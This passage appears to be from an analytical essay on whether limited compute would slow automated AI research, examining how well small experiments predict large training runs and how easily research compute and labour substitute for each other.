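Forethought argues that scale-dependence could either slow future algorithmic progress or help it. If scale-dependent methods produced most past gains, research on fixed hardware should be slower than the historical rate suggests. But each increase in compute may also make new methods useful, and developers may not have found most of the methods that would help at today's scale. An intelligence explosion that began with training runs of 10³² FLOP might draw on many improvements that are useless at 10²⁷ FLOP.

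Larger runs may also make discoveries easier to recognise. Forethought imagines a world that had never found the transformer. At 2026 scale, the gap would be so wide that even a very badly built transformer would obviously beat an LSTM, but in a small experiment, careful tuning of the LSTM could hide the advantage. If so, more compute would partly replace good judgement about which ideas to pursue, and automated researchers on fixed hardware would have to rely more on that judgement.

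Some measurements support the case for slower progress, but they come from very small models. The case for faster progress depends on how many undiscovered methods would help at the scale where training runs stop growing, and nobody has estimated that number.

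## How well do small experiments predict results at large scale?

Researchers found many past improvements in experiments far below frontier scale, but a list of these successes leaves out the ideas that looked good in small tests and then failed at large scale. Small experiments save compute for a laboratory planning its next model only if they usually show which ideas will fail.

We need to know how quickly an experiment loses value as the run researchers want to predict gets larger relative to it. Davidson said compute can be a hard bottleneck only if that value falls about tenfold with each order of magnitude of difference in size. Several controlled tests from 2025 and 2026 provide evidence on this.

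### Testing an idea on a ladder of models

To test a proposed change, developers compare models trained with and without it at a series of increasing sizes, which they call a ladder. They then fit a curve to each set of losses, usually of the form

loss = E + a × C^(−b)

where C is training compute, E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, a sets the height of the curve and b sets how fast it falls. Extending both curves to the size of the planned run gives a prediction of whether the change will help there. If the prediction is good, the developers check it with a larger run before they commit.

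Sholto Douglas, a researcher who has worked at leading AI companies, described this process to the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel, citing a graph in OpenAI's GPT-4 report. Each dot on the graph represents a smaller model, and a smooth curve through the dots estimates the final model's performance.

A ladder saves compute because few ideas reach the top. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 ideas. It tests all of them at 0.001% of the final run's compute, the best 100 at 0.01%, the best ten at 0.1% and the best one at 1%. Each round uses 1% of the final run's compute, so the whole search uses 4%. Testing all 1,000 ideas at 1% would take as much compute as ten final runs, which is 250 times as much as the ladder uses.

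A laboratory that saves compute this way loses any good idea that does badly in an early round. If each of the three cuts has a four-in-five chance of keeping the best idea, that idea has about an even chance of reaching the last round. But the example shows that a laboratory can require a near-frontier experiment before it adopts any idea and still do almost all of its searching in small experiments.

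### Curves that cross

A ladder of increasingly large training runs can also mislead if it stops too early. Suppose the current method has a loss of 3.20 at 10¹⁸ FLOP and a new method has a loss of 3.15, and that more compute cannot reduce either loss below 1.70. With every tenfold increase in compute, the part of the loss above 1.70 shrinks by 12% under the current method but by only 11% under the new one. The new method would then have the lower loss at 10¹⁸ FLOP but the higher loss above about 10²¹ FLOP.

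| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss, current method | Loss, new method | Gain from the new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 3.200 | 3.150 | 1.84-fold |
| 10¹⁹ | 3.020 | 2.991 | 1.50-fold |
| 10²⁰ | 2.862 | 2.849 | 1.23-fold |
| 10²¹ | 2.722 | 2.722 | None |
| 10²³ | 2.492 | 2.510 | 0.67-fold (a loss) |
| 10²⁵ | 2.313 | 2.341 | 0.44-fold (a loss) |

A laboratory that tested the new method only at 10¹⁸ FLOP would conclude that it makes compute nearly twice as effective. But if the laboratory then used the new method in a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the current method could have produced an equally good model with 44% of the compute.

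Tests at 10¹⁸, 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ FLOP would have revealed the problem, even though the new method performs better in all three. Its gain shrinks by the same proportion each time, and if that pattern continued for one more step, the new method would start to do worse than the old one at 10²¹ FLOP. The six runs, one for each method at each scale, use about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP in total, or 0.002% of the compute for the final run.

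The measurements have to be precise, however. The new method's lead in loss is about 0.05, then 0.03, then 0.01, but two runs of the same method can also differ because they start from different random numbers. If they can differ by 0.02, the laboratory can't tell from one set of runs whether the lead is shrinking. Repeating the whole ladder ten times and averaging the results would help a great deal, and would use only about 0.02% of the final run's compute.

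Repeating small experiments doesn't help if the curve changes shape beyond the largest one. Douglas said that researchers never know whether a trend will hold, and Patel remarked that for every smooth curve in a published report there must be many runs that went flat.

### Choosing training data

*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025), the largest public test of small-scale prediction, trained 1,050 language models on 25 collections of text, in 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). For every pair of collections, it checked whether the small models' results correctly predicted which collection produced the better 1-billion-parameter model, judged by ten multiple-choice benchmarks.

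Experiments on models with 150 million parameters gave the correct pick about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Larger models also trained on proportionally more text, so compute rose with the square of model size. The prediction therefore spanned a factor of about 44 in compute, or 1.6 orders of magnitude.

The group's predictions improved when they replaced the share of questions a small model gets right with the probability it gives to the right answer, which can rise long before the model starts to answer correctly. On several benchmarks, including MMLU and two sets of programming problems, small models trained with 0.01% of the large models' compute then predicted the better collection more than 80% of the time.

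This decline is much gentler than a hard bottleneck would require. If value fell tenfold with each order of magnitude, an advantage of 30 percentage points over guessing at a gap of 1.6 orders of magnitude would shrink to about a tenth of a point at a gap of 4. The comparison is rough because one figure is an average over ten benchmarks, while the other covers only the benchmarks where the finer measure worked best. Other benchmarks were much harder to predict from small experiments of any size.

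Ranking collections at one size can't show whether their curves will cross at a larger size, which limits this kind of prediction. Magnusson and colleagues often saw trends cross, though they found it hard to tell real crossings from noise. They also tried eight ways of fitting curves to results from several sizes, and none was more efficient than ranking the collections at one size. Rankings at 150 million parameters were correct for 80% of pairs at 1 billion, so crossings between those sizes can't have changed the winner in much more than a fifth of cases.

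### Two tests of optimizers

Results are less reassuring for optimizers, the rules that adjust a model's parameters during training. The standard optimizer is AdamW, and several newer ones, such as Muon, are supposed to be up to twice as fast. AdamW adjusts each parameter separately, while Muon adjusts a whole table of parameters together.

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall et al., 2025) compared eleven optimizers on models from 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. The amount of training text ranged from the standard 20 tokens (short pieces of text) per parameter to 160. The largest run used about 680 times as much compute as the smallest.

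The Muon optimizer was up to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on the smallest models but only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion parameters. Curves fitted to 16 runs predict that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters with the standard amount of training text. This is a short extrapolation, because that run would need only about four times the compute of the largest run in the study.

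Many of the larger claims for new optimizers depended on comparison with a poorly tuned baseline. In one widely copied set-up, Wen and colleagues made AdamW up to twice as fast by changing only the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters. So a method that looks twice as good in a small test and then fails in a large one may have had no real advantage at small scale either.

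They also found that the ranking of two optimizers could reverse late in a run, as the learning rate fell. So stopping unpromising experiments early, one of the savings Davidson hopes for from automated researchers, could rule out the better optimizer.

Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) suspected that the shrinking gains came from badly chosen settings on the larger models. Developers can try many learning rates on a small model, but doing so on a large one takes too much compute, so they need a rule for how the settings should change with size. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, they derived such rules mathematically for Muon and two similar optimizers. They tuned each optimizer thoroughly at 190 million parameters, then used the rules to choose settings for models of up to 1.4 billion.

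With the right rules for scaling their settings, all three optimizers stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW across a roughly 50-fold range of compute. The advantage quickly disappeared when the settings were left unadjusted. Scaling Muon's settings by a rule that suits AdamW reduced Muon's speed-up to less than 1.1 times at 1.4 billion parameters.

This doesn't prove that Wen and colleagues were wrong. They fitted separate rules for each optimizer from experiments at twelve combinations of model size and data, and a full search at 1.2 billion parameters confirmed the rule for AdamW. They didn't report a similar check for Muon. The two groups also used different amounts of text, and the 1.1-fold figure comes from models trained on eight times the standard amount. Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model, was trained with a version of Muon, but one successful run can't show how AdamW would have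 done.

Still, the work by Qiu and colleagues suggests that some ideas fail at large scale because of how researchers scaled them, and that better theory can help small experiments predict results at larger scales. They caution that researchers may need more careful studies when a network's width grows more than tenfold.

### Predicting reinforcement learning

Until recently, developers had no established way to predict the results of reinforcement learning. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on the problem, where a GPU-hour is one hour's work by one chip. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and fitted the results to an S-shaped curve:

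R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here R is the share of problems the model solves after training with compute C, and R₀ is the share it solves at the start. A is the ceiling R approaches with unlimited compute, C_mid is the compute at which R has made half the possible gain, and B sets how steeply R rises.

The curves for two methods can cross because one may climb faster while the other has a higher ceiling. Training on small batches of problems looked better at first, but large batches overtook it. A limit of 32,000 tokens per answer, rather than 14,000, slowed early progress but led to a higher final score. The group could often identify the better method before the curves crossed by estimating the ceiling, A, from the early part of a run.

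They tested most individual choices with about 4,000 GPU-hours each, then used the best ones in a run of 100,000 GPU-hours, which is 1.4 orders of magnitude larger. The formal prediction covered a much smaller gap. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the large run and predicted the second half, a gap of 0.3 orders of magnitude. For a larger model, they predicted performance at 45,000 GPU-hours from the first 16,000, a gap of about 0.45 orders of magnitude.

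Both predictions were accurate, but they were about the continued training of the same model. Developers who can predict the second half of a run from the first can stop bad runs sooner. They still need to know whether a method that works on a small model will work on a large one. Khatri and colleagues' evidence on this is that their combined recipe also trained smoothly on one larger model.

### Ideas found by agents

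In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, had an AI agent search for improvements to his nanochat program. The agent edited the training code, ran a short experiment, kept the change if the loss fell, and repeated. According to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), the agent tried about 700 changes in two days on a 12-layer network and kept about 20. The changes it kept also worked on a 24-layer network, where together they cut the time needed to match GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80 hours.

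If the network's width grew in proportion to its depth, and its training data in proportion to its size, the larger model would take about 64 times as much compute, which means the findings carried across 1.8 orders of magnitude. Fortune (2026) quotes Karpathy's prediction that all leading labs will work this way, using many agents to tune small models and then "promote the most promising ideas to increasingly larger scales". He admitted this is much more complex at frontier scale, since his agent only had to edit 630 lines of code.

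Some of what agents find this way is probably specific to the test. *Auto-research*, by adlrocha, describes a session of ten and a half hours on one H100 in which halving the batch size gave the largest gain. The agent tunes the program for the chip it runs on, and adlrocha notes that the results don't transfer between machines. Small batches also looked best early in reinforcement learning but fell behind later. To guard against this kind of result, nanochat's public leaderboard accepts only changes that should work across model depths, according to its rules on the documentation site Mintlify.

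METR (2026) counts the nanochat speed-ups as anecdotal evidence of how much agents contribute to AI research. They are also another modest success in predicting larger-scale results from small experiments, though the models were far smaller than any a laboratory would sell.

The table compares the gaps in all these tests.

| Test | Largest run | Gap in orders of magnitude | Did the small-scale result hold? |
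|---|---|---|---|
| Magnusson and colleagues, ranking at one size | 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 1.6 | In about 80% of pairs |
| Magnusson and colleagues, finer measure | 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 4 | In over 80% of pairs, on some benchmarks |
| Wen and colleagues, Muon | 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP | 2.8 | Partly: the gain fell from 1.4-fold to 1.1-fold |
| Qiu and colleagues, Muon and similar | 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 1.7 | Yes, with the right scaling rules |
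| Khatri and colleagues | 100,000 GPU-hours | 0.3 | Yes, within the same run |
| Karpathy's agent | 1.8 hours of training | About 1.8 | Yes |

The largest pretraining runs in these tests used 5.5 to 6.5 orders of magnitude less compute than Grok 4's. The tests show that results often carry over from one small scale to another. Only the leading laboratories can test whether results carry over equally well from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP, and they rarely publish failures.

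### What practitioners report

People who work at those laboratories describe small experiments as less reliable than they appear in the published tests. Douglas told Patel that changes that help at small scale can hurt at large scale. Researchers have long lists of ideas, he said, and the hard part is choosing which to pursue on imperfect information. He also said that one reason to keep training large models, even when small ones are cheaper, is that a team that keeps improving efficiency at one size may drift toward methods that don't scale, and only large runs would reveal it.

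The commenter cited this interview for the guess that developers usually test new methods within two orders of magnitude of the final run, but Douglas gave no such figure. He described testing an idea at several scales in turn, which fits the ladder example above, where the first test is at 0.001% of full size and the last is at 1%. So the commenter could be right about the scale at which developers confirm a method, even if they do most of their searching at much smaller scales.

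The five researchers whom Forethought interviewed in March 2024 disagreed about how much time a fully automated company would save on experiments by running each one at the smallest scale that would work. One researcher said 5% and another 15% to 20%. A third said tenfold, and a fourth said that doing so "massively speeds things up". The fifth gave no number but thought it would save more time than eliminating all bugs, a saving this researcher put at 1.5- to 2-fold.

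Two of the five therefore thought that present experiments are about as small as they can usefully be, and at least two thought they are far too large. One researcher also pointed out that the main limit on small experiments is usually the time people need to write the code. Automated coding would make it much easier to run many of them, but that helps only if their results hold at large scale.

Nathan Lambert, who helped develop the open model Tülu 3, makes a different objection in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*. He argues that ladders work for things researchers can score, such as loss, but that much of AI research depends on looking through data, building intuition and sometimes launching a large run on a hunch. In his view, nobody decided to train GPT-3 because of a small gain in a narrow measure. He gives the example of a small set of artificial instructions that unexpectedly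 improved Tülu 3's mathematics and reasoning, which he calls a lucky find.

Greenblatt replied in the comments that the forecast Lambert was criticising already allows for this. It assumes large speed-ups only once AI systems match the best human researchers at the whole job, including the messy parts. That answers the objection about skill, but judging hunches well may depend on having seen large runs succeed and fail, and a laboratory short of compute could give its automated researchers few such runs to learn from.

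### The minimum size for a useful experiment

Some experiments fail because the model is too weak to show any effect, which is a different problem from crossing curves. Davidson raised this problem with studying skills such as tool use in GPT-2-sized models. A researcher Forethought interviewed made a similar point about training on human feedback, which works on GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may do nothing for GPT-1 or GPT-2.

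Reinforcement learning shows how this happens. In the set-up that Khatri and colleagues used, the model attempts each problem 16 times, and training makes the better attempts more likely. If all 16 fail, no attempt is better than the others and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time has an 81% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts. That chance falls to 15% at a 1% success rate, and to about one in 600 at 0.01%. So below some level of ability, good and bad training methods both produce no improvement.

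Magnusson and colleagues saw a similar pattern in pretraining. On three of their ten benchmarks, small models were almost useless for choosing between collections of text until compute passed a threshold, after which their predictions improved steadily. The threshold depended partly on how performance was measured. On programming problems, small models had almost no predictive value when scored by the number of correct answers, but the finer measure raised the accuracy of their predictions to 80%. It did not help on two sets of mathematics problems.

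This minimum doesn't rise with the frontier, which favours the eventual-scale view. Suppose that research on human feedback needs a model as capable as GPT-3, which took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train. That was a frontier run in 2020, so an observer might have concluded that such research has to happen at the frontier. Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, enough to train more than 1,600 models like GPT-3.

Researchers can reduce the compute needed for experiments even further by training a capable model once and then trying many kinds of later training on copies of it. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used less than 4% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining.

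The moving-target view still partly holds for the newest kinds of training. To reward agents for completing research projects that take days, a laboratory needs a model that sometimes succeeds at them, and in 2026 perhaps only the strongest models do. Graders rejected both papers that agents wrote for Kirgis and colleagues, so those agents would have learned nothing from a reward based only on acceptance. Such work has to start near the frontier of ability, but it can continue on models of the same ability after the frontier advances.

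## Do compute and researchers substitute for each other once frontier scale is counted?

The leading laboratories rarely publish how well their small experiments predict large runs, but their spending is indirect evidence. As chips get cheaper, a laboratory that can learn from small experiments has good reason to buy many more chips per researcher. In 2025, Whitfill and Wu used this idea to estimate how easily research compute and labour replace each other. The two looked like strong substitutes when compute was counted in FLOP, but almost perfect complements when it was counted in near-frontier experiments. The second result would mean that unlimited automated researchers on fixed chips could barely speed up progress, but a gap in the data makes that result weaker than it looks.

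### How the formula sets a speed ceiling

Both estimates use the constant-elasticity formula that critics of a software intelligence explosion had borrowed from studies of manufacturing. Forethought writes it as

Y = [α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where Y is the pace of progress, K is compute and L is labour. All three equal 1 today. The weight α, between 0 and 1, is the importance of compute at present. If α is 0.5, 1% more compute and 1% more labour each speed up progress by about 0.5%. The number ρ sets the elasticity of substitution, σ, through σ = 1/(1 − ρ). A ρ of −0.4 gives an elasticity of about 0.7, a ρ of zero gives exactly 1, and a positive ρ gives more than 1.

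The speed ceiling is the value Y approaches as L grows without limit while K stays at 1. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero, so Y approaches α^(1/ρ). With equal weights, this limit is 2^(−1/ρ), which is 32 when ρ is −0.2 and about 6 when ρ is −0.4.

| ρ | Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
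| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | No ceiling |

Davidson had heard that economists' estimates of ρ run from −1.2 to −0.15, which gives ceilings from just under 2 to about 100. He thinks ρ for AI research is most likely between −0.2 and 0, and says that values in that range give similar results until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. The table only partly supports this, since the results for −0.2 and 0 already differ threefold when labour has grown 1,000-fold.

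He distrusts the economic estimates partly because they come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold. They also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter ones. Forethought cites a survey by the forecasters Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. The median guess was sixfold. If that's right, a ρ of −0.4 is too low for AI research, because this one improvement would already produce all the speedup that unlimited labour could.

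The weights matter about as much as ρ. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that when a firm minimises its costs, an input's weight equals its share of spending. OpenAI reportedly spent $1 billion on research compute and $700 million on salaries in 2024. That puts the weight on compute at 59% and, at a ρ of −0.4, lowers the ceiling to just under 4. But a commenter on Whitfill and Wu's work guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would raise its output 1.5-fold, and doubling its chips 1.18-fold. Those guesses imply a weight on compute of about 29% and, at the same ρ, a ceiling of about 22.

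### What Whitfill and Wu estimated

Whitfill and Wu put the formula inside an equation like Jones's:

growth rate of A = F^λ × A^(−β)

A is the efficiency of AI methods, and F is research effort, calculated from compute and labour with the constant-elasticity formula. As before, λ allows for duplicated work and β measures how much harder improvements become to find. The analysis then assumes that AI systems can do all the labour. With fixed hardware, the number of automated researchers rises in proportion to A, because more efficient systems take less compute to run.

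Whether progress accelerates without limit then depends on the elasticity:

- Above 1, research effort eventually grows as fast as A does, so progress explodes if λ is greater than β.
- At exactly 1, effort grows more slowly, as A^(1 − α), and λ × (1 − α) has to be greater than β.
- Below 1, fixed compute caps research effort, and progress explodes only if β is negative, meaning that improvements get easier to find. A constant human workforce would then be enough to cause an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu think fairly implausible.

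A high elasticity is therefore not enough, because the ratio of λ to β must also be more than 1 if the elasticity is above 1, and more than 2 if it is exactly 1 and the weights are equal. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* collects published estimates of this ratio for software, with central values from 0.8 to 4.

To estimate the elasticity, Whitfill and Wu assume that laboratories minimise their costs. With w as the wage and r as the price of a FLOP, the formula then implies

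ln(K/L) = constant + σ × ln(w/r)

Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages. If the elasticity is 0.5, the laboratory uses about three times as much compute per researcher, and compute's share of its budget falls. If the elasticity is 2, it uses a hundred times as much, and the share rises. Greenblatt had noted informally that a low elasticity implies AI companies would spend a shrinking share of their budgets on compute as chips got cheaper, which seems plainly false.

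The data consist of 27 observations, one per laboratory per year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Eleven are from DeepMind. Headcounts come from a commercial database that doesn't separate researchers from other staff. Wages come from DeepMind's and OpenAI's financial accounts where possible, and otherwise from job advertisements, salary websites and similar sources. Compute prices are cloud rental rates for the chips each laboratory was probably using. Whitfill and Wu say that much of this is guesswork, and they widen their margins of error to allow for it.

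With compute counted in FLOP, they estimate an elasticity of 2.58. For the other model, they replace compute with the number of near-frontier experiments:

E = x × K_res/K_tra

Here K_res is research compute, K_tra is training compute, and x allows for learning from smaller runs. If an experiment at a thousandth of full size is informative enough, x is 1,000. The estimated elasticity is then −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this estimate is well within the margin of error of zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

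The table gives the results for different parts of the data, with standard errors in brackets that allow for uncertainty in the data.

| Data used | Compute in FLOP | Near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2.58 (0.68) | −0.10 (0.30) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.63) | −0.77 (0.57) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.42) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.81) | −0.01 (0.42) |

The contrast between the columns remains under every change, but the data since 2020 don't rule out an elasticity of 1 or less, even when compute is measured in FLOP.

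Whitfill and Wu say they would choose the near-frontier model if they had to, and they conclude that compute could be a major bottleneck. They say the evidence doesn't change their minds by a huge amount, because the sample is small and the data is unreliable.

### What the near-frontier estimate measures

In the near-frontier model, the price of an experiment is the price of a FLOP times the size of the training run. The equation to estimate becomes

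ln(K_res/L) = constant + σ × ln(w/r) + (1 − σ) × ln K_tra

If x never changes, it disappears into the constant.

Whitfill and Wu had no record of research compute, so they assumed that every laboratory spent a third as much on it as on training compute in every year. They took this ratio from press reports about OpenAI's spending in 2024, although the real ratio has probably varied a good deal. E is therefore always x/3 in their data.

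Their paper doesn't follow this through the regression, but the algebra is short. Replacing K_res with K_tra/3 turns the left side into ln K_tra − ln 3 − ln L. Training compute is now on both sides of the equation and cancels out, leaving

−ln L = constant + σ × ln(w/r) − σ × ln K_tra

The coefficient on relative prices, which Whitfill and Wu take as their estimate of the elasticity, reflects only how headcount moved with prices once the regression controls for training compute. If they had set research compute at a tenth of training compute, or at ten times training compute, the coefficient would be the same. An estimate near zero means that hiring had no clear relation to the relative price of compute. It doesn't show whether laboratories ran fewer near-frontier experiments as those experiments became more expensive, because the number of experiments is fixed in the data.

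Whitfill and Wu warn in a footnote that the near-frontier estimate "could be badly wrong", because a fixed ratio essentially assumes that the number of frontier experiments has been constant.

The fixed ratio also undermines their reason for preferring the near-frontier model. They argue that if the model with compute in FLOP were correct, adding training compute to the regression shouldn't change the elasticity, and it does. But in their data, training compute is research compute multiplied by three, so adding it means explaining research compute with itself. That would change the result even if the FLOP model were correct. They also call this argument "far from airtight", but for a different reason.

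The estimate of 2.58 also depends on the ratio, because it too uses training compute as a proxy for research compute. Another commenter pointed out that the data imply OpenAI used about $30 million of research compute in 2023 and 2024, when it reportedly spent at least $1 billion on it in 2024 alone. Whitfill and Wu replied that such an error is harmless if it is unrelated to the relative price of compute. That condition is hard to meet because compute got cheaper throughout the period, so any error that grew or shrank over the years would be related to its price.

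### One decade under three assumptions

A rough calculation shows how much the result depends on what is counted. It assumes a decade in which training compute and research compute both grow 4.4-fold a year, computing per dollar rises 30% a year, wages stay flat, and a laboratory's headcount grows 20-fold over the whole decade. These are round figures, not Whitfill and Wu's data. The middle row uses Barnett's finding that the compute behind a typical innovation grew 2.53-fold a year.

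| Size of a useful experiment | Price of one, relative to wages | Useful experiments per researcher | Implied elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays fixed | Down 14-fold | Up 140,000-fold | 4.5 |
| Grows 2.53-fold a year | Up 780-fold | Up 13-fold | None possible |
| Grows with the frontier | Up 200,000-fold | Down 20-fold | 0.25 |

The low elasticity in the last row doesn't depend much on the fixed ratio. If the number of near-frontier experiments had fallen fivefold, as a comparison of AlexNet with GPT-4.5 suggests, the elasticity would be 0.38. To get an elasticity of 1, the number per researcher would have to fall 200,000-fold. If only near-frontier experiments count and laboratories minimise costs, then labour is a poor substitute for those experiments, because laboratories kept buying them while their price rose enormously.

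But this result depends mostly on the premise that only near-frontier experiments count, which the spending data can't test. If the useful experiment size stays fixed instead, the same purchases imply that compute and researchers are strong substitutes.

The middle row is a bigger problem because it is closest to the evidence from past discoveries. Useful experiments became far more expensive relative to staff, but laboratories bought more of them per researcher. A firm that minimises costs with unchanging weights would not do that at any elasticity. Perhaps compute became more important to research over the decade, which would change α, or laboratories weren't minimising costs. Either explanation would make the other two rows unreliable as well.

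There are independent reasons to doubt that AI companies minimise costs. The commenter who guessed at the effects of doubling Anthropic's inputs calculated that its ratio of compute spending to staff spending was about nine times the ratio that would minimise costs. Whitfill and Wu replied with OpenAI's reported spending, which gives a ratio that is still three or four times too high if the guesses are right. They agreed that the costs of hiring very fast, or discounts for buying chips in bulk, could bias their estimates.

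### Counting better software

Better methods let a laboratory run more experiments of a given capability on the same chips, but the original estimate for compute in FLOP left this out. After readers pointed this out, Whitfill and Wu redid the estimate, assuming that efficiency doubles every eight months. The elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10. A value below 1 suggests that compute and researchers are complements, but 0.89 is too close to 1 to be sure. The near-frontier estimate didn't change, because better methods raise the effective compute of the experiment and the training run equally. That would no longer hold if a laboratory held frontier scale fixed, which would also change the conditions for an explosion.

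The new figure appears to come from a mistake. In Whitfill and Wu's equation for it, better software lowers the price of effective compute but doesn't raise the quantity the laboratory gets. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, compute per researcher rises 100-fold, and software becomes 100 times as efficient. Without software, the elasticity is 2, because 100 is the square of 10. With software included, effective compute is 1,000 times cheaper relative to wages and each researcher has 10,000 times as much of it, so the elasticity is 4/3. Their equation gives 2/3 because it compares the 1,000-fold fall in price with only the 100-fold rise in chips.

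When prices and quantities follow steady trends, counting software properly moves an elasticity above 1 closer to 1 but never below it. The correction adds software's share of the fall in price to the elasticity of 0.89. That share is probably between two thirds and four fifths, since efficiency that doubles every eight months improves much faster than hardware prices fall. Compute and labour would then be substitutes again, with a corrected elasticity of around 1.5 to 1.7, though this estimate would still depend on the same guesses about research compute.

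### An abacus, a slow researcher and slower aliens

Greenblatt tested the formula with extreme cases. In one, a laboratory has today's chips but only one researcher, Bob, who is as good as the median employee but thinks ten times more slowly. By Greenblatt's estimate, a ρ of −0.4 implies that even billions of superintelligent colleagues would speed up Bob's work only about fourfold, yet real laboratories are obviously more than four times as fast as Bob. In another case, a laboratory has today's staff, but its only computer is a man with an abacus. By the same reasoning, modern chips would speed up that laboratory's work only about fourfold.

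Davidson answered that the sixfold ceiling assumes that neither compute nor researchers are a hard limit at the start. He thinks this is true of real laboratories, which pay very high salaries for top researchers and also want more chips. It wouldn't be true in Greenblatt's cases. Bob's company would pay almost nothing for more chips because Bob couldn't use the ones he already had, and the laboratory with the abacus would gain almost nothing from another researcher.

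The formula supports Davidson here. If the inputs are in balance for a laboratory with 4,000 researchers and ρ is −0.4, Bob's laboratory would progress at about 1/7,000 of the normal pace, and doubling its compute would speed it up by less than 1%. These cases show that equal weights may not fit and need checking, but they don't show that the formula is wrong.

The abacus is a harder test for the near-frontier model, which counts experiments relative to the laboratory's own training runs. If the man with the abacus spends three hours on the final model for every hour on experiments, the laboratory has as many near-frontier experiments as Whitfill and Wu assign to OpenAI. The model then implies that, with the same staff and methods, the laboratory would make algorithmic progress as fast as OpenAI, which can't be right. A defender could reply that no model small enough for an abacus can learn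 anything useful, so these experiments shouldn't count. But that reply introduces an absolute minimum size, so an experiment's usefulness no longer depends only on its distance from the frontier.

Greenblatt imagined aliens who think more slowly than people to test what happens near the present level of labour. Davidson called this probably the strongest argument against the near-frontier view. Greenblatt guessed that if the aliens thought ten times more slowly than people, their company would be about ten times slower than OpenAI. He argued by symmetry that employees who were as good as the best and ten times faster should make a company perhaps ten times faster.

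Under the formula, this symmetry is only partial, because adding labour speeds up progress by less than an equal cut slows it. With a ρ of −0.4 and equal weights, if cutting labour by some factor slows progress tenfold, increasing it by the same factor speeds progress up about 3.2-fold. If the elasticity is zero, as in the near-frontier estimate, the increase has no effect, which would mean that the returns to better researchers stop exactly at the level human researchers happen to have reached.

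That would be less of a coincidence than it sounds, because a firm with perfectly complementary inputs would buy them in exactly the right proportion. But adding only researchers or only experiments would then gain the firm nothing, and laboratories seem to value both. One reader doubted that high salaries prove this, since famous researchers also help a company attract investors.

Greenblatt also suggested a model that would avoid most of his own objections. In this model, more compute always speeds up progress, but labour can only multiply the pace up to a limit that is about the same however much compute there is. He found this somewhat plausible, but thought it odd that if compute and labour grow together for long enough, more labour eventually becomes worthless. Davidson found this less odd, because training runs grow with compute, and at some point researchers may learn nothing about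 them from very small experiments and be unable to design the large experiments any better. He doubted that this limit would apply before progress had sped up tenfold.

Waiting for results could also limit progress. If each experiment depends on the result of the last and can't be shortened beyond some point, progress depends on how many experiments a laboratory can run one after another, not on how much compute it has. Davidson raised this possibility because the growth of compute since AlexNet isn't evidence against it. He didn't believe it would keep the speed-up below tenfold, since the same reasoning would imply that other sciences stop benefiting from more research beyond some point, which he said has never happened.

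### What would give a better estimate

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu wrote with other economists, calls the pair's 2025 findings inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues say it is unclear whether the need for experimental compute rises with training compute. Forecasters still need a number, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, from October 2026, uses an elasticity of substitution of 0.61 between research tasks, with a range from 0 (perfect complements) to 0.83. The values 0.61 and 0.83 come from an Epoch AI model of the whole economy. The paper leaves experimental compute out of its own model.

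Cunningham and colleagues would ideally have laboratories randomly assign teams different amounts of labour and experimental compute. This is expensive, but it would cost less with AI agents as the labour. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, so it already chooses between using a chip for labour and using it for an experiment. If the two were substitutes, we would expect labour's share to grow as agents improve. But it would also grow if agents were simply taking over work from human programmers, and the 100-fold growth probably began from a tiny share.

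Their cheapest proposal is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answers could settle whether the elasticity is close to zero, because doubling researchers alone would then achieve almost nothing. But they could hardly distinguish between higher values. With equal weights, doubling researchers speeds up progress 1.38-fold if ρ is −0.4 and 1.41-fold if ρ is zero, a difference too small for any manager to judge. With 1,000 times the researchers, the same two values give speed-ups of 5-fold and 32-fold.

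Another question would address frontier scale directly: how much would twice the compute help if the next training run also had to be twice as large? On a strict moving-target view, the extra compute wouldn't help at all.

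## Could a laboratory keep its training runs at a fixed size?

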